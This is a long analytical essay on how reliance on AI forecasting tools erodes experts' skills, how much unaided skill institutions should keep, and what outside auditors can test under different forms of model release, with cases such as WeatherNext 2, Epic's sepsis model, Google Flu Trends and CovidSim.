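
Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where K is the staff's skill, G is what the tool adds (zero during an outage), 0.25 is what the basic checks add, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a share between 0 and 1.

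Suppose training raises K from 1 to 2. During an outage, the share of errors caught rises from 30% to 44%. With a weak tool working (G = 2.25), it rises from 59% to 68%. With a very good tool (G = 16), it rises only from 99.4% to 99.6%. The training costs the same in all three cases, so an organisation with a very good tool has little reason to pay for it except to prepare for an outage.

The table shows what happens to three organisations that differ only in their tool. In each, the tool works for a long time and then fails.

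| Tool | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the tool works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented parameters, not from any real organisation. In the model, people with no training in the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so the staff with the best tool have lost most of their advantage over untrained people.

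Over a long history, the organisation with the best tool misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest tool. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. This is not due to carelessness, since it counts all the harm from missed errors.

Organisations that bear only part of the harm from errors keep even less skill. With the middle tool, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the tool first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. This should worry public services, because most of the damage from a missed storm warning falls on the people in the storm's path.

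### How far to trust the result

The result depends on the tool substituting for skill, so that a better tool makes skill less useful as long as the tool works. Some tools make skill more useful, because only an expert can interpret their output. An institution can find out which kind it has by testing skilled and less skilled people with and without the tool. If the tool helps skilled people more than others at telling sound cases from flawed ones, the result may not hold.

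The model also assumes that people and the tool provide independent evidence. Forecasters who start from the tool's guidance share some of its errors, so adding their evidence to the tool's overstates the total evidence.

Nobody has measured how fast forecasters lose skill, and the colonoscopy studies do not give a rate for doctors. Estimating the rate would take a lot of testing. Gan and Gan calculate that testing the middle organisation, whose skill is 2.46, on 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones would measure its skill with a standard error of about 0.8. That is about twice the loss in one period, which is 0.37.

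Real outages may also be worse than those in the model. A hurricane can cut off a data feed and create the need for a good forecast at the same moment, whereas the model assumes that errors arrive at a constant rate. A tool that goes wrong without anyone noticing also does more damage than one that stops, because people continue to follow it. Regularly scoring the tool on new cases is the best defence against unnoticed errors.

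The direction of the result is plausible for many institutions, but none should use the percentages to plan its staffing.

### Calculating the reserve

An institution can instead set a minimum standard, such as catching at least half of all errors at any point in an outage. This avoids estimating how often outages will happen, which is hard when they are rare. The institution needs enough skill to meet the standard until new training takes effect.

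Suppose that the standard requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that begins when the tool fails first counts four periods later. An office that starts with exactly 1 has 0.90 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth, so it meets the standard only in the first. To have 1 in the fourth period, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

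and its skill then runs 1.372, 1.235, 1.111, 1.000. In general, the starting stock is the required level divided by the share of skill that survives each period, raised to the power of the delay minus one. For a required level of 1, this gives:

| Skill lost per period | Training counts after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
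| 15% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 3.12 |

Losing skill quickly does much more harm when training is slow. An institution that does not know how fast it loses skill can protect itself by training people faster.

Training already under way reduces the reserve of skill an institution needs. If training is expected to add 0.2 in the third period, the office in the example can start with 1.125 instead of 1.372. Manual work during the outage also reduces the reserve needed if people regain skill by doing it. A one-night outage requires no extra margin, because forecasters don't lose their skill overnight, but the office must already have the required level of skill when the outage starts.

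The same arithmetic roughly applies to staffing. If an office must always have eight forecasters who can work unaided, loses a tenth of them each year and needs four years to train a replacement, it should have 11.

A strict standard can require far more skill than an institution would otherwise keep. In Gan and Gan's illustration, catching 90% of errors in an outage, with false alarms on 5% of sound cases, takes a skill level of 8.31, more than three times the middle organisation's. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound cases lowers the requirement to 4.26. A weather office could therefore plan to issue more precautionary warnings while its model is down, though the public will tolerate only so many false alarms.

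### When skill matters only if the AI fails

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, reach a different conclusion about better tools. In their model, an AI system does a task better than a worker. The firm can still give the worker some of the work, which lowers current output but builds skill for later. If the AI fails, the worker does the whole task alone.

They distinguish improvements in the AI's *capability*, which is how good its output is when it works, from improvements in its *reliability*, which is how often it works. For a firm whose workers cannot leave, an expected gain in reliability reduces how much skill is worth keeping, since the firm will need it less often. An expected gain in capability does not change that amount, because the worker's skill adds nothing to output while the AI is working.

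In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, skill is useful all the time, so a better tool reduces the value of skill even if it fails just as often. Which model suits an institution depends on whether its experts still improve on the AI's output. At the hurricane centre, the specialists' forecasts of storm strength often beat DeepMind's, but their track forecasts mostly do not. Better AI forecasts of strength would therefore weaken the case for keeping specialists skilled at forecasting it, as Gan and Gan predict. The case for keeping their skill at forecasting track has largely weakened in this way already, and the main reason left is that the AI might fail or be wrong.

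Reliability also makes skill harder to keep. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails. At the learning and forgetting rates in one of their examples, about 57% of the work has to go through workers for them to keep their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The exact percentages mean little, but Bainbridge's operators also had trouble keeping their skill when automation was reliable.

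The firm in this model gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because bringing them up to a useful standard is cheapest. It lets its best workers decline toward that standard. This could be a serious mistake for a weather service, because a single measure of skill cannot show that only one forecaster can recognise a very rare kind of storm.

The pattern can reverse when workers can change jobs and all firms pay the same wage for the same skill. A firm can then attract good workers by offering work that builds their skills, which gives it a reason to invest in its best people. But workers can take those skills elsewhere, so if they care little about building skills, firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave. Offering unaided practice might help a public service with fixed pay scales recruit, though nobody has tested this on forecasters.

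### How an accounting firm lost a skill

Organisations in these models know that their skill is fading. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied one that did not. It was an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 it introduced software to handle its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose value accountants write down over time under complicated tax rules. The software worked very well for seven years. During that time, the accountants' skills declined through steps that reinforced one another:

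1. The software saved time and made almost no mistakes, so the accountants relied on it more.
2. Because nothing went wrong, they stopped following how it made its calculations, keeping up with the tax rules and checking its reports.
3. As their skills faded, doing the work by hand became harder, which gave them another reason to rely on the software.
4. Managers saw higher efficiency and no errors, so they did not enforce training. One accountant went to outside courses and passed on the lessons, but the others did not have to attend the courses, and nobody tested them.

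Unlike a neural network, this software could show the logic behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked. The explanations may even have reassured them that they could look whenever they needed to.

In 2015 managers replaced the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. They did not realise how much work the old software had been doing, and the new system had no functions for fixed assets. The accountant who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that didn't match. Nobody had been allocating certain differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants had not known the old software had done this for them.

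The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier to find the errors. It then made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

The evidence for this account is 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. They described events from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. The case also mixes loss of skill with failure to acquire it, because two of the accountants joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the difficult parts of the work.

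After the change, the head of the unit asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the software's report. Asking this question years earlier might have exposed the problem. A forecast office could ask its staff the same kind of question about tonight's track.

The firm's recovery is some evidence against the gloomier prediction in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). In the paper's model, human skill collapses suddenly once AI passes about 85% on its scale of capability, and people who have lost nearly all their skill hardly ever recover. But the accountants had not lost everything, since they had old records and experienced colleagues to learn from. The model's rates of forgetting are also weakly supported, because each of its four field-specific rates rests on a single result. One of these results comes from the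 Polish colonoscopy study, and the model treats the whole decline found there as lost skill.

### Many institutions with the same error

When institutions adopt the same model, each may become more accurate while the group becomes more vulnerable. Suppose five neighbouring weather offices each miss 10% of dangerous storms. If their misses are unrelated, all five will miss the same storm about once in 100,000 storms. If all five follow one model, they will all miss one storm in ten. Each office misses 10% of storms in both cases, so none of them can discover the problem by checking only its own forecasts.

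Using different suppliers may not solve this. The three learned models in the study of record-breaking weather came from different developers but tended to err on the same records.

Institutions that share a model are also less useful as backups for one another. The US National Weather Service has neighbouring offices support those that are temporarily short of staff, according to Gazeta News' *Serviço Nacional de Meteorologia dos EUA enfrenta temporada de furacões* (2026). This solves the staffing problem, but a neighbour that follows the same guidance will probably make the same mistakes. Offices that support each other should therefore compare their forecast errors, and at least one of them should keep forecasting by a different method.

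### Responsibility without the means to check

An expert who signs a forecast is usually held responsible for its errors, even when the expert had no practical way to find them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

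The accountants were close to this position, since they were legally responsible for reports they no longer understood. They could have used the software's explanations, so they deserve some of the blame. A forecaster who follows an opaque model has no explanations to consult. If the managers who chose the model do not answer for its errors, they have less reason to pay for the practice that would help forecasters catch those errors.

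An organisation can also be responsible for work that depends on experts it does not control. The US Federal Aviation Administration is responsible for the safety of more than 45,000 flights a day, but the meteorologists who advise its air traffic controllers work for the National Weather Service. AVweb's *GAO Flags Urgent Aviation Meteorologist Shortage* (2025) reports that 69 of these meteorologists were on duty in June 2025, compared with 90 positions in a 2016 agreement. When GAO, the US Congress's auditor, raised the shortage, aviation officials replied that staffing was an internal matter for the Commerce Department, which oversees the weather service.

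Government Executive (2025) reports that the aviation agency accepted GAO's recommendation to address the risks. The agency also said its future arrangement would probably include 64 meteorologists in field support, partly because technology had made meteorology more efficient. That may be true on ordinary days, but the agency would have to test the meteorologists without the technology to find out whether 64 are enough during an outage.

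### Buyers who can no longer judge their suppliers

A weather service that buys an AI model needs people who know what a good forecast looks like, can choose difficult past storms to test it on, and will notice if it raises too many false alarms. If they leave or lose those skills, the service has to rely on what the supplier chooses to tell it.

The accounting firm made two mistakes of this kind. Its managers dropped a product without knowing what it did, and they bought a replacement without noticing what it lacked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a supplier gains bargaining power over a customer that has lost its own expertise. (Dependence on a provider's computers adds to this.)

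The hurricane centre was in a stronger position because it tested AI models with outside partners before using any of them. To stay in that position, a service should keep its own test cases and have its own staff score every new model on them, which also gives the staff useful practice.

### The models and observations behind the AI

A forecasting service that retired its physics-based model in favor of a learned one would save a great deal of computing. But it would lose a second forecast to compare against, and most learned models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and for the starting point of each forecast. Newer models that take in observations directly may reduce this dependence.

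Every kind of model needs observations, and the United States has been collecting fewer important observations of some types. Weather balloons measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind at different heights. Brookings' *How politics is weakening America's weather service* lists stations that suspended balloon launches or cut them from twice a day to once, and reports that launches ended at Kotzebue, Alaska.

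In October 2025, a storm in the Bering Sea forced about 1,000 people in Alaska from their homes. According to The New Republic's *Weather Service Scrambles in Hurricane Season After Trump Purge*, weather models forecast the storm incorrectly, and more than half of the area's scheduled balloon launches did not happen in the days before it. Rick Thoman, a retired Weather Service meteorologist, called it "inconceivable" that the missing data had made no difference.

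Thoman is probably right that the missing balloon data made some difference, but nobody can say how much, because the measurements were never taken. Researchers could estimate the typical effect by rerunning forecasts of other Alaskan storms without the balloon data. Weather services also use balloons to verify forecasts, so cutting launches leaves them with less evidence that their forecasts have got worse.

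Satellites are a longer-term worry. GAO's *Geostationary Weather Satellites* (2026) examines the programme that will replace the satellites now monitoring the United States. According to news.at's *US-Wettersatelliten*, which reports on GAO's findings, the government has reduced the plan from six satellites with five instruments each to four with two each. The present spare satellite will probably reach the end of its life in October 2032, months before the first new one is fully ready. If one of the two active satellites failed during that gap, the country would no longer have complete coverage. The agency that runs the satellites has agreed to prepare contingency plans.

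One of the cancelled instruments is a new lightning detector. Forecasters use the current one to watch for rapid strengthening in hurricanes, according to Business Today's *Trump satellite cuts could set US weather forecasting back nearly a decade*. The hurricane centre's specialists have forecast rapid strengthening particularly well, so the cut may leave them with less evidence for a task where people still add a lot.

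### Losing people faster than they can be replaced

The US National Weather Service lost about 600 employees in 2025, roughly 15% of its staff. A union official quoted in CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* said most of them were experienced employees who took early retirement. Some forecast offices could not maintain 24-hour coverage that year, according to a Commerce Department report cited in EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026).

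The service had hired more than 300 people by the end of June 2026, Gazeta News reports, and was advertising another 150 posts for early-career meteorologists. Hiring restores staff numbers much faster than skill. Alan Gerard, who worked for the service and its parent agency for 35 years, told CBS News that newcomers are meant to work for a period with experienced colleagues. Thoman said that Alaska has no schools of meteorology, so everyone has to learn its weather on the job, and "there are no old-timers left" to help them.

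In the reserve calculation, a sudden loss of staff does more harm than its size suggests. An office that starts with a skill level of 1.372 and loses 15% of it has 1.166 left, so it falls below the required level in the third period of an outage instead of lasting all four. The real loss is probably larger, because the people who left had more skill than average. They would also have trained their replacements, so the training delay grows too.

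None of this shows that forecasts have become worse. EconoTimes notes that federal records do not link the staff losses to any particular failure in forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. But better models can hide a loss of skill, so the service will learn how much skill it has lost only by testing its forecasters without the models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a safeguard for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Gan and Gan's summary, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

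The articles leave out the problem that Bainbridge described. They do not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how an organisation should show that those overseers could manage during an outage. A hospital might appoint a well-qualified doctor and keep a training certificate on file. An annual unaided test would show whether the doctor can still do the job without AI three years later, which the certificate would not.

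These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is built into products or serves as a safety component of them. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms the first date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The rules may not cover a weather service, because they apply to particular uses of AI and not to forecasting in general.

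Institutions that are covered have about a year or more to measure their experts' unaided performance before the rules apply.

### When to let a skill go

Keeping a skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. Drivers who use only automatic cars rarely need to change gear by hand. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager at the firm still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard. This view is reasonable, since the firm had seven years of faster work and then about two difficult years.

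Gan and Gan's figures also support letting some skill go rather than choosing a poor tool to keep staff in practice. With skill fixed at the levels in their table, the organisation with the best tool misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, as long as fewer than about 19% of errors arise during outages. If 1% do, it misses about 1.5% of all errors, compared with 13.3% for the organisation with the weakest tool.

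An organisation could, however, use the best tool and also pay for a reserve. In the illustration, guaranteeing that staff catch at least half of the errors in any outage raises the costs of the organisation with the best tool by about 15%. That may be worth paying for a hurricane centre but not for a company that forecasts ice-cream sales.

An institution can keep a small reserve of independent skill, or even none, if something else gives enough protection in time. It may have a second system that is accurate enough and unlikely to fail with the first, or outside experts who can arrive before the next important decision. It may also be able to postpone the decision or suspend the service. A hospital can postpone some routine screening for a week, but a forecast office can't wait that long to forecast an approaching hurricane. An office with several good models needs little reserve in case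 one of them fails, but more in case it loses observations that they all depend on.

Some skills are worth protecting because they have several uses. A forecaster who can read raw observations can work through an outage, spot a bad input, help evaluate a new model and teach newcomers. Skill at correcting one model's recurring errors lacks these other uses, so an office can let it go when it retires that model.

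The accounting firm lost its skill without deciding to give it up, and its accountants had to write their manuals after the software was gone. An institution that chooses to give up a skill should record what will replace it and how long it would take to relearn. It should also keep manuals and worked cases, which cost little to store.

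## What outsiders can test under each form of release

An institution that lets some of its own skill lapse may rely on outsiders to find a model's faults. *External scrutiny* means testing by people who neither built the system nor depend on its builder. University researchers, rival companies and other weather services all do this, but what they can find depends on what the developer releases.

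### Five levels of access

A developer might publish only its latest forecasts, or everything including the training data. In the table, a *query interface* lets outsiders send the model their own inputs and receive its outputs. *Open weights* are published parameters that anyone can download and run.

| Test | Published forecasts only | Archive of past forecasts | Query interface | Open weights | Weights, code and training data |
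|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the forecasts | From the day someone starts saving them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score them by situation | After years of saving them | If the archive has enough cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change an input | No | No | If users can supply the starting data | Yes | Yes |
| Make a hindcast of a chosen event | No | No, but the archive may contain a forecast of it | If users can supply the starting data | Yes | Yes |
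| Retrain the model | No | No | Rarely | Further training only | Yes |
| Trace an error to the training data | No | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes |

Outsiders can test a model's accuracy if its forecasts are published. Jacobs reports that Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami compared DeepMind's track errors with those of other models over 13 named storms before the 2025 season had ended. He needed only the forecasts and the storms' actual positions. But someone has to save the forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and outsiders can't use them to test how the model would have handled a storm from 2005.

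With an archive of past forecasts, outsiders can test a model without waiting for new outcomes. Researchers have used one shared archive for two decades to compare ensemble forecasts from weather centres around the world, as the European weather centre, ECMWF, describes in *TIGGE at 20* (2026).

A well-designed archive can also answer some questions that would otherwise require running the models. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of ten-day forecasts from physics-based, learned and hybrid models, to which 11 institutions have contributed. The forecasts start on 122 dates in 2024, and the organisers chose that year to avoid the learned models' training data. One set starts from each institution's own estimate of the atmosphere, and another starts from ECMWF's. If a model does badly from its own institution's estimate but well from ECMWF's, the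 starting data are probably at fault, whereas if it does badly from both, the problem is probably in the model.

With open weights, outsiders can run a model as often as they like on any past date for which they have starting data. The study of record-breaking weather by Zhang, Engelke and colleagues needed models that could be run this way. Outsiders can also train the model further on their own data, but they have to retrain it from scratch to find out what it would have learned from different data. The experiment that left strong cyclones out of FourCastNet's training data required this kind of retraining.

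Hindcasts can overstate a model's skill if the model was trained on the weather being tested. According to *WeatherNext 3* (2026), the public WeatherNext 2 forecasts come from a version that Google trained on data up to the end of 2025. A hindcast of Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025, would partly test that version's recall of its training data. Researchers who avoid the training years have fewer cases to test. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of African rainfall that includes GraphCast, GenCast and the WeatherNext 2 design, accepts some overlap with the training years to get a larger sample.

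### Where queries fall short

People who audit AI systems disagree about how much they can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot learn enough this way for a rigorous audit. They mostly discuss language and image models, but several of their arguments apply to forecasting.

A model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. If an auditor tests a model on n independent cases and sees no serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Forty years of daily weather is about 14,600 cases, so even a perfect record would not rule out a failure rate of one day in 5,000. The rate that can't be ruled out is actually higher, because consecutive days resemble each other and so aren't independent cases. The record is also weak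 evidence of how the model would handle weather that did not occur in those forty years.

Auditors who see only outputs also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a forecast of storm strength is wrong, they cannot tell whether the error came from the model or from a correction that someone applied afterwards. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

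Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have *white-box access*, which includes the model's parameters and internal activity. Auditors can then calculate, rather than guess, which small change to an input would alter the output most. Vonich and Hakim did this with GraphCast in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024). They worked backwards through the network to find starting conditions that would have produced a better forecast of the heatwave, and cut the ten-day forecast error in the region by more than 90%. The same changes improved Pangu-Weather's forecast by a similar amount, so the original error probably came mostly from the starting data and not from GraphCast. Outsiders could not have learned this from an archive of GraphCast's forecasts.

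Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have *outside-the-box access*, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. This access helps auditors choose what to test and trace faults to decisions made during development.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries provide evidence about the actual system, work whatever its internal design, and show how it will behave in use. An auditor who had read all the documentation but never run the model would lack this evidence. The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more. Both differ from Google's position when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, which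 was that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Testing outputs is easier to justify for weather models than for chatbots, because forecasts can be checked every day against the observed weather. Outputs are usually enough to measure a forecasting model's accuracy in common situations, but they are much weaker evidence of why it fails or what it would predict in weather unlike any on record.

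### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can test a secret model if it runs on their own patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a maker of medical-record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, small enough for a statistician to read easily, but it was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With the warning threshold the hospital used, the results were:

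| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model gave no warning | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were right. It flagged about 18% of all stays, so random warnings at the same rate would have caught about 18% of the cases. Warnings are most useful when doctors have not already acted. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

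Wong and colleagues also found that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold, suitable for a team that wanted to miss few cases, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more patients, and the 63% does not depend on the threshold.

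In 2022 Epic changed its sepsis model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022), the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Relying on those orders was a serious flaw in the original, because the resulting alerts may have reflected what the doctor already suspected. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

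A later Michigan study supports this worry. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did about as well as guessing on the predictions it made before doctors had begun to act on suspected sepsis.

These studies found that the model performed poorly, and they eventually identified one likely reason. Outsiders still could not retrain the model to test whether its poor performance came mainly from different patients, a different definition of sepsis or the antibiotic orders. They also needed a hospital with patient records, good statisticians and a willingness to publish unflattering results about a product it was using.

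### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows what outsiders can do when they have a model's past estimates but not the model itself. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from web searches how many Americans were visiting a doctor with a flu-like illness. The official figures came out a week or two later, so anyone could check the estimates against them.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, reported that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. They compared its average error with that of two simple alternatives, in percentage points of doctors' visits:

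| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from older official figures | 0.311 |
| The two combined | 0.232 |

Flu Trends was less accurate than the simple projection but still contained information that the projection lacked. Outsiders found a way to halve its error using only the published numbers.

Outsiders could not reproduce the Google Flu Trends model itself. Google had searched 50 million terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points, which makes accidental matches very likely. It chose 45 terms but never published the full list. Lazer and colleagues said that even someone with all of Google's data could not have repeated the original analysis from the published description. A Google tool that supposedly showed how Flu Trends was built did not return the same terms.

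This mattered because the overestimates had two plausible explanations. News coverage might have frightened healthy people into searching for flu, or Google's own changes to its search engine might have altered what people typed. Lazer and colleagues thought the second was more likely because Google had reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. They would have needed the terms and the search records to settle the question. Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

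### CovidSim

In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain could die of Covid-19 if nobody did anything to stop it. Their model, later called CovidSim, influenced the government's decision to impose a lockdown, but outsiders could not see the code. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, said it was thousands of lines long, largely undocumented and more than 13 years old.

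The team published a version of the code in April, after outside programmers had helped to clean it up. Users soon reported that, in some configurations, the program gave different results from the same settings and the same random numbers. The model was meant to be run many times and averaged, so the reliability of the averages mattered more than this inconsistency, which critics treated as proof that the forecasts were worthless. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge reran the main analyses with the public code and obtained results mostly within 5% of the original report's.

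Outsiders could also change the inputs. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* that 19 of the model's 940 parameters affected its output most, and that the model magnified uncertainty about them by up to 300%. This was a more serious problem than the programming faults, because the original report gave readers little idea of how uncertain its numbers were.

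The public code was a cleaned-up version, so outsiders still could not inspect exactly what the team had run in March. Reproducing the numbers did not show that the assumptions about people and the virus were right. Nobody could directly compare the estimate of 510,000 deaths with the actual death toll, because the estimate was for an epidemic without countermeasures and Britain took countermeasures.

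CovidSim was still much easier to examine than a neural network. Its parameters stood for things such as how long an infected person takes to become infectious, so an epidemiologist could judge whether a value was reasonable.

### The release of WeatherNext 2

On 6 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *WeatherNext* that it was releasing the code and weights for WeatherNext 2 and for the cyclone model that ran during the 2025 hurricane season. It also released a small version of WeatherNext 2 that anyone can run in a free online notebook.

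Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and the other materials under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution. Both licences permit commercial use. Van Weelie (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones* that the earlier GraphCast and GenCast weights could not be used commercially. The change widens the range of possible testers, because an insurer or an energy trader can now test the model on its own business and keep using it if the results are good.

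Some outside testing came before the release. In April 2026, a page of verification results from the US research centre NCAR, *Medium-range Real-time AI NWP Convective Hazard Forecasts*, already listed what appears to be WeatherNext 2's average forecast. A referee of the cyclone paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet and colleagues, 2026), had independently scored the model's live forecasts and found its probability forecasts of storm strength and rapid intensification better than those of existing models.

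The referees' reports also show that the code they received did not include the model's architecture or weights, which limited what they could check. One referee objected that the paper's main comparison favoured cautious models that miss many storms, because it covered only cases in which every model had made a forecast. The referee asked for each model's hit rate. Another objection was that the paper advertised forecasts up to 15 days ahead but gave little evidence beyond five. Outsiders can investigate both questions now that the weights are public.

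The best outside evidence since the release comes from Wessel and colleagues, who found that heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the European centre's physics-based ensemble had predicted three days ahead. For WeatherNext 2 the ratio was 0.97, so its probabilities were close to right. They also mapped the scores and found that WeatherNext 2's temperature forecasts were worse than the physics-based ones in western Central Africa. Forecasters there should know about this weakness, which a global average would not show.

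An archive of forecasts would have been enough for this test, without the model weights, as it was for much of the earlier scrutiny of Google's models. Wessel and colleagues used 2022 because forecasts from all the ensembles were available for that year.

The evidence on cyclones is strong but less independent than it may look. Several of the National Hurricane Center's staff, including some who write its annual verification reports, co-wrote the cyclone paper and helped to develop the model they were scoring. They had good reasons to work with Google, and the centre publishes its forecast errors so that others can check them. McNoldy's preliminary results also put DeepMind's model ahead of the others in 2025, which is useful confirmation given the staff's involvement.

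In *WeatherNext Cyclones*, an outside developer known as kashif has adapted the cyclone model's public weights to a widely used software library. According to the same page, the hurricane centre used a post-processed version of the model's forecasts. A hindcast with the public weights may therefore differ from the guidance that specialists saw, so researchers studying the specialists' decisions will also need the centre's stored guidance.

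Even Google DeepMind does not fully understand why the model works so well. Meteorologists had expected accurate forecasts of storm strength to require very fine detail, but the model uses data on a grid of about 28 km. The company calls the reason an open research question and hopes outside researchers will help answer it.

### ECMWF's and NOAA's models

ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, comes closer to the last column of the table. The centre publishes the model's weights and the Anemoi software it trains with, and anyone can download the ERA5 reanalysis, which makes up most of the training data. An outside group with enough computing power could train a similar model with certain storms left out of the data and see what changed.

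Google's public repository contains WeatherNext 2's code, weights and demonstration notebooks. Much of the model's training data is also public, but outsiders who want to retrain it may have to reconstruct more of the training procedure. One referee of the cyclone paper thought they could conceivably do so from the code supplied for review and the published GraphCast code.

Open weights let NOAA, the US weather agency, build its learned global model, AIGFS, by training GraphCast further on the agency's own data (NOAA, 2026). AIGFS began operating in December 2025. When NOAA introduced it, the agency said that AIGFS improved on its physics-based model in several respects but forecast the strength of tropical cyclones less well.

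NOAA can test and update AIGFS without asking Google, but the model may still have faults inherited from GraphCast. A country that uses AIGFS to check GraphCast should therefore not expect a very independent check. AIFS is a better check because ECMWF trained it separately, although AIFS and GraphCast were trained on much of the same reanalysis data.

### What public comparisons can establish

Several projects now score models from different developers in the same way. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks AI and physics-based models every day on live forecasts, using standard measures and open tools. Live forecasts are a strong test because developers can't have trained their models on weather that hasn't happened yet. Google cites Brightband's results as independent support for its newer model, WeatherNext 3.

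Developers in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest submit live forecasts for three and four weeks ahead, a range at which the weather is very hard to predict. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two 13-week periods, between September 2025 and February 2026. Teams entered 74 named models, 39 of which forecast every variable for at least one full period.

The MicroDuet model consistently led the rankings. It uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and did significantly better than the originals on temperature, pressure and rain. The best purely data-driven and hybrid models showed little significant improvement over ECMWF's forecasts except for rain. The best system at this range still relies on physics-based forecasts.

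MicroDuet's repeated success is much better evidence of skill than a single win would be. A 13-week period contains only 13 weekly forecasts at each lead time, and with many entrants, one will do well by luck. But if 39 equally good models had competed in both periods, the chance that the same one would win twice at a given lead time would be only about 1 in 39.

Although the organisers had no description of four of the models that Talib and colleagues classified, they could still score them. Scores based on outputs are just as valid for a model that outsiders cannot describe, but nobody can tell from them why the model did well or whether it shares its faults with another.

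ECMWF will add regional scores to the competition, show each model's type, and release the forecasts as soon as submissions close instead of after 13 weeks (ECMWF, 2026). A weather service that did not take part will then be able to save the forecasts for its own region and score them against its own stations.

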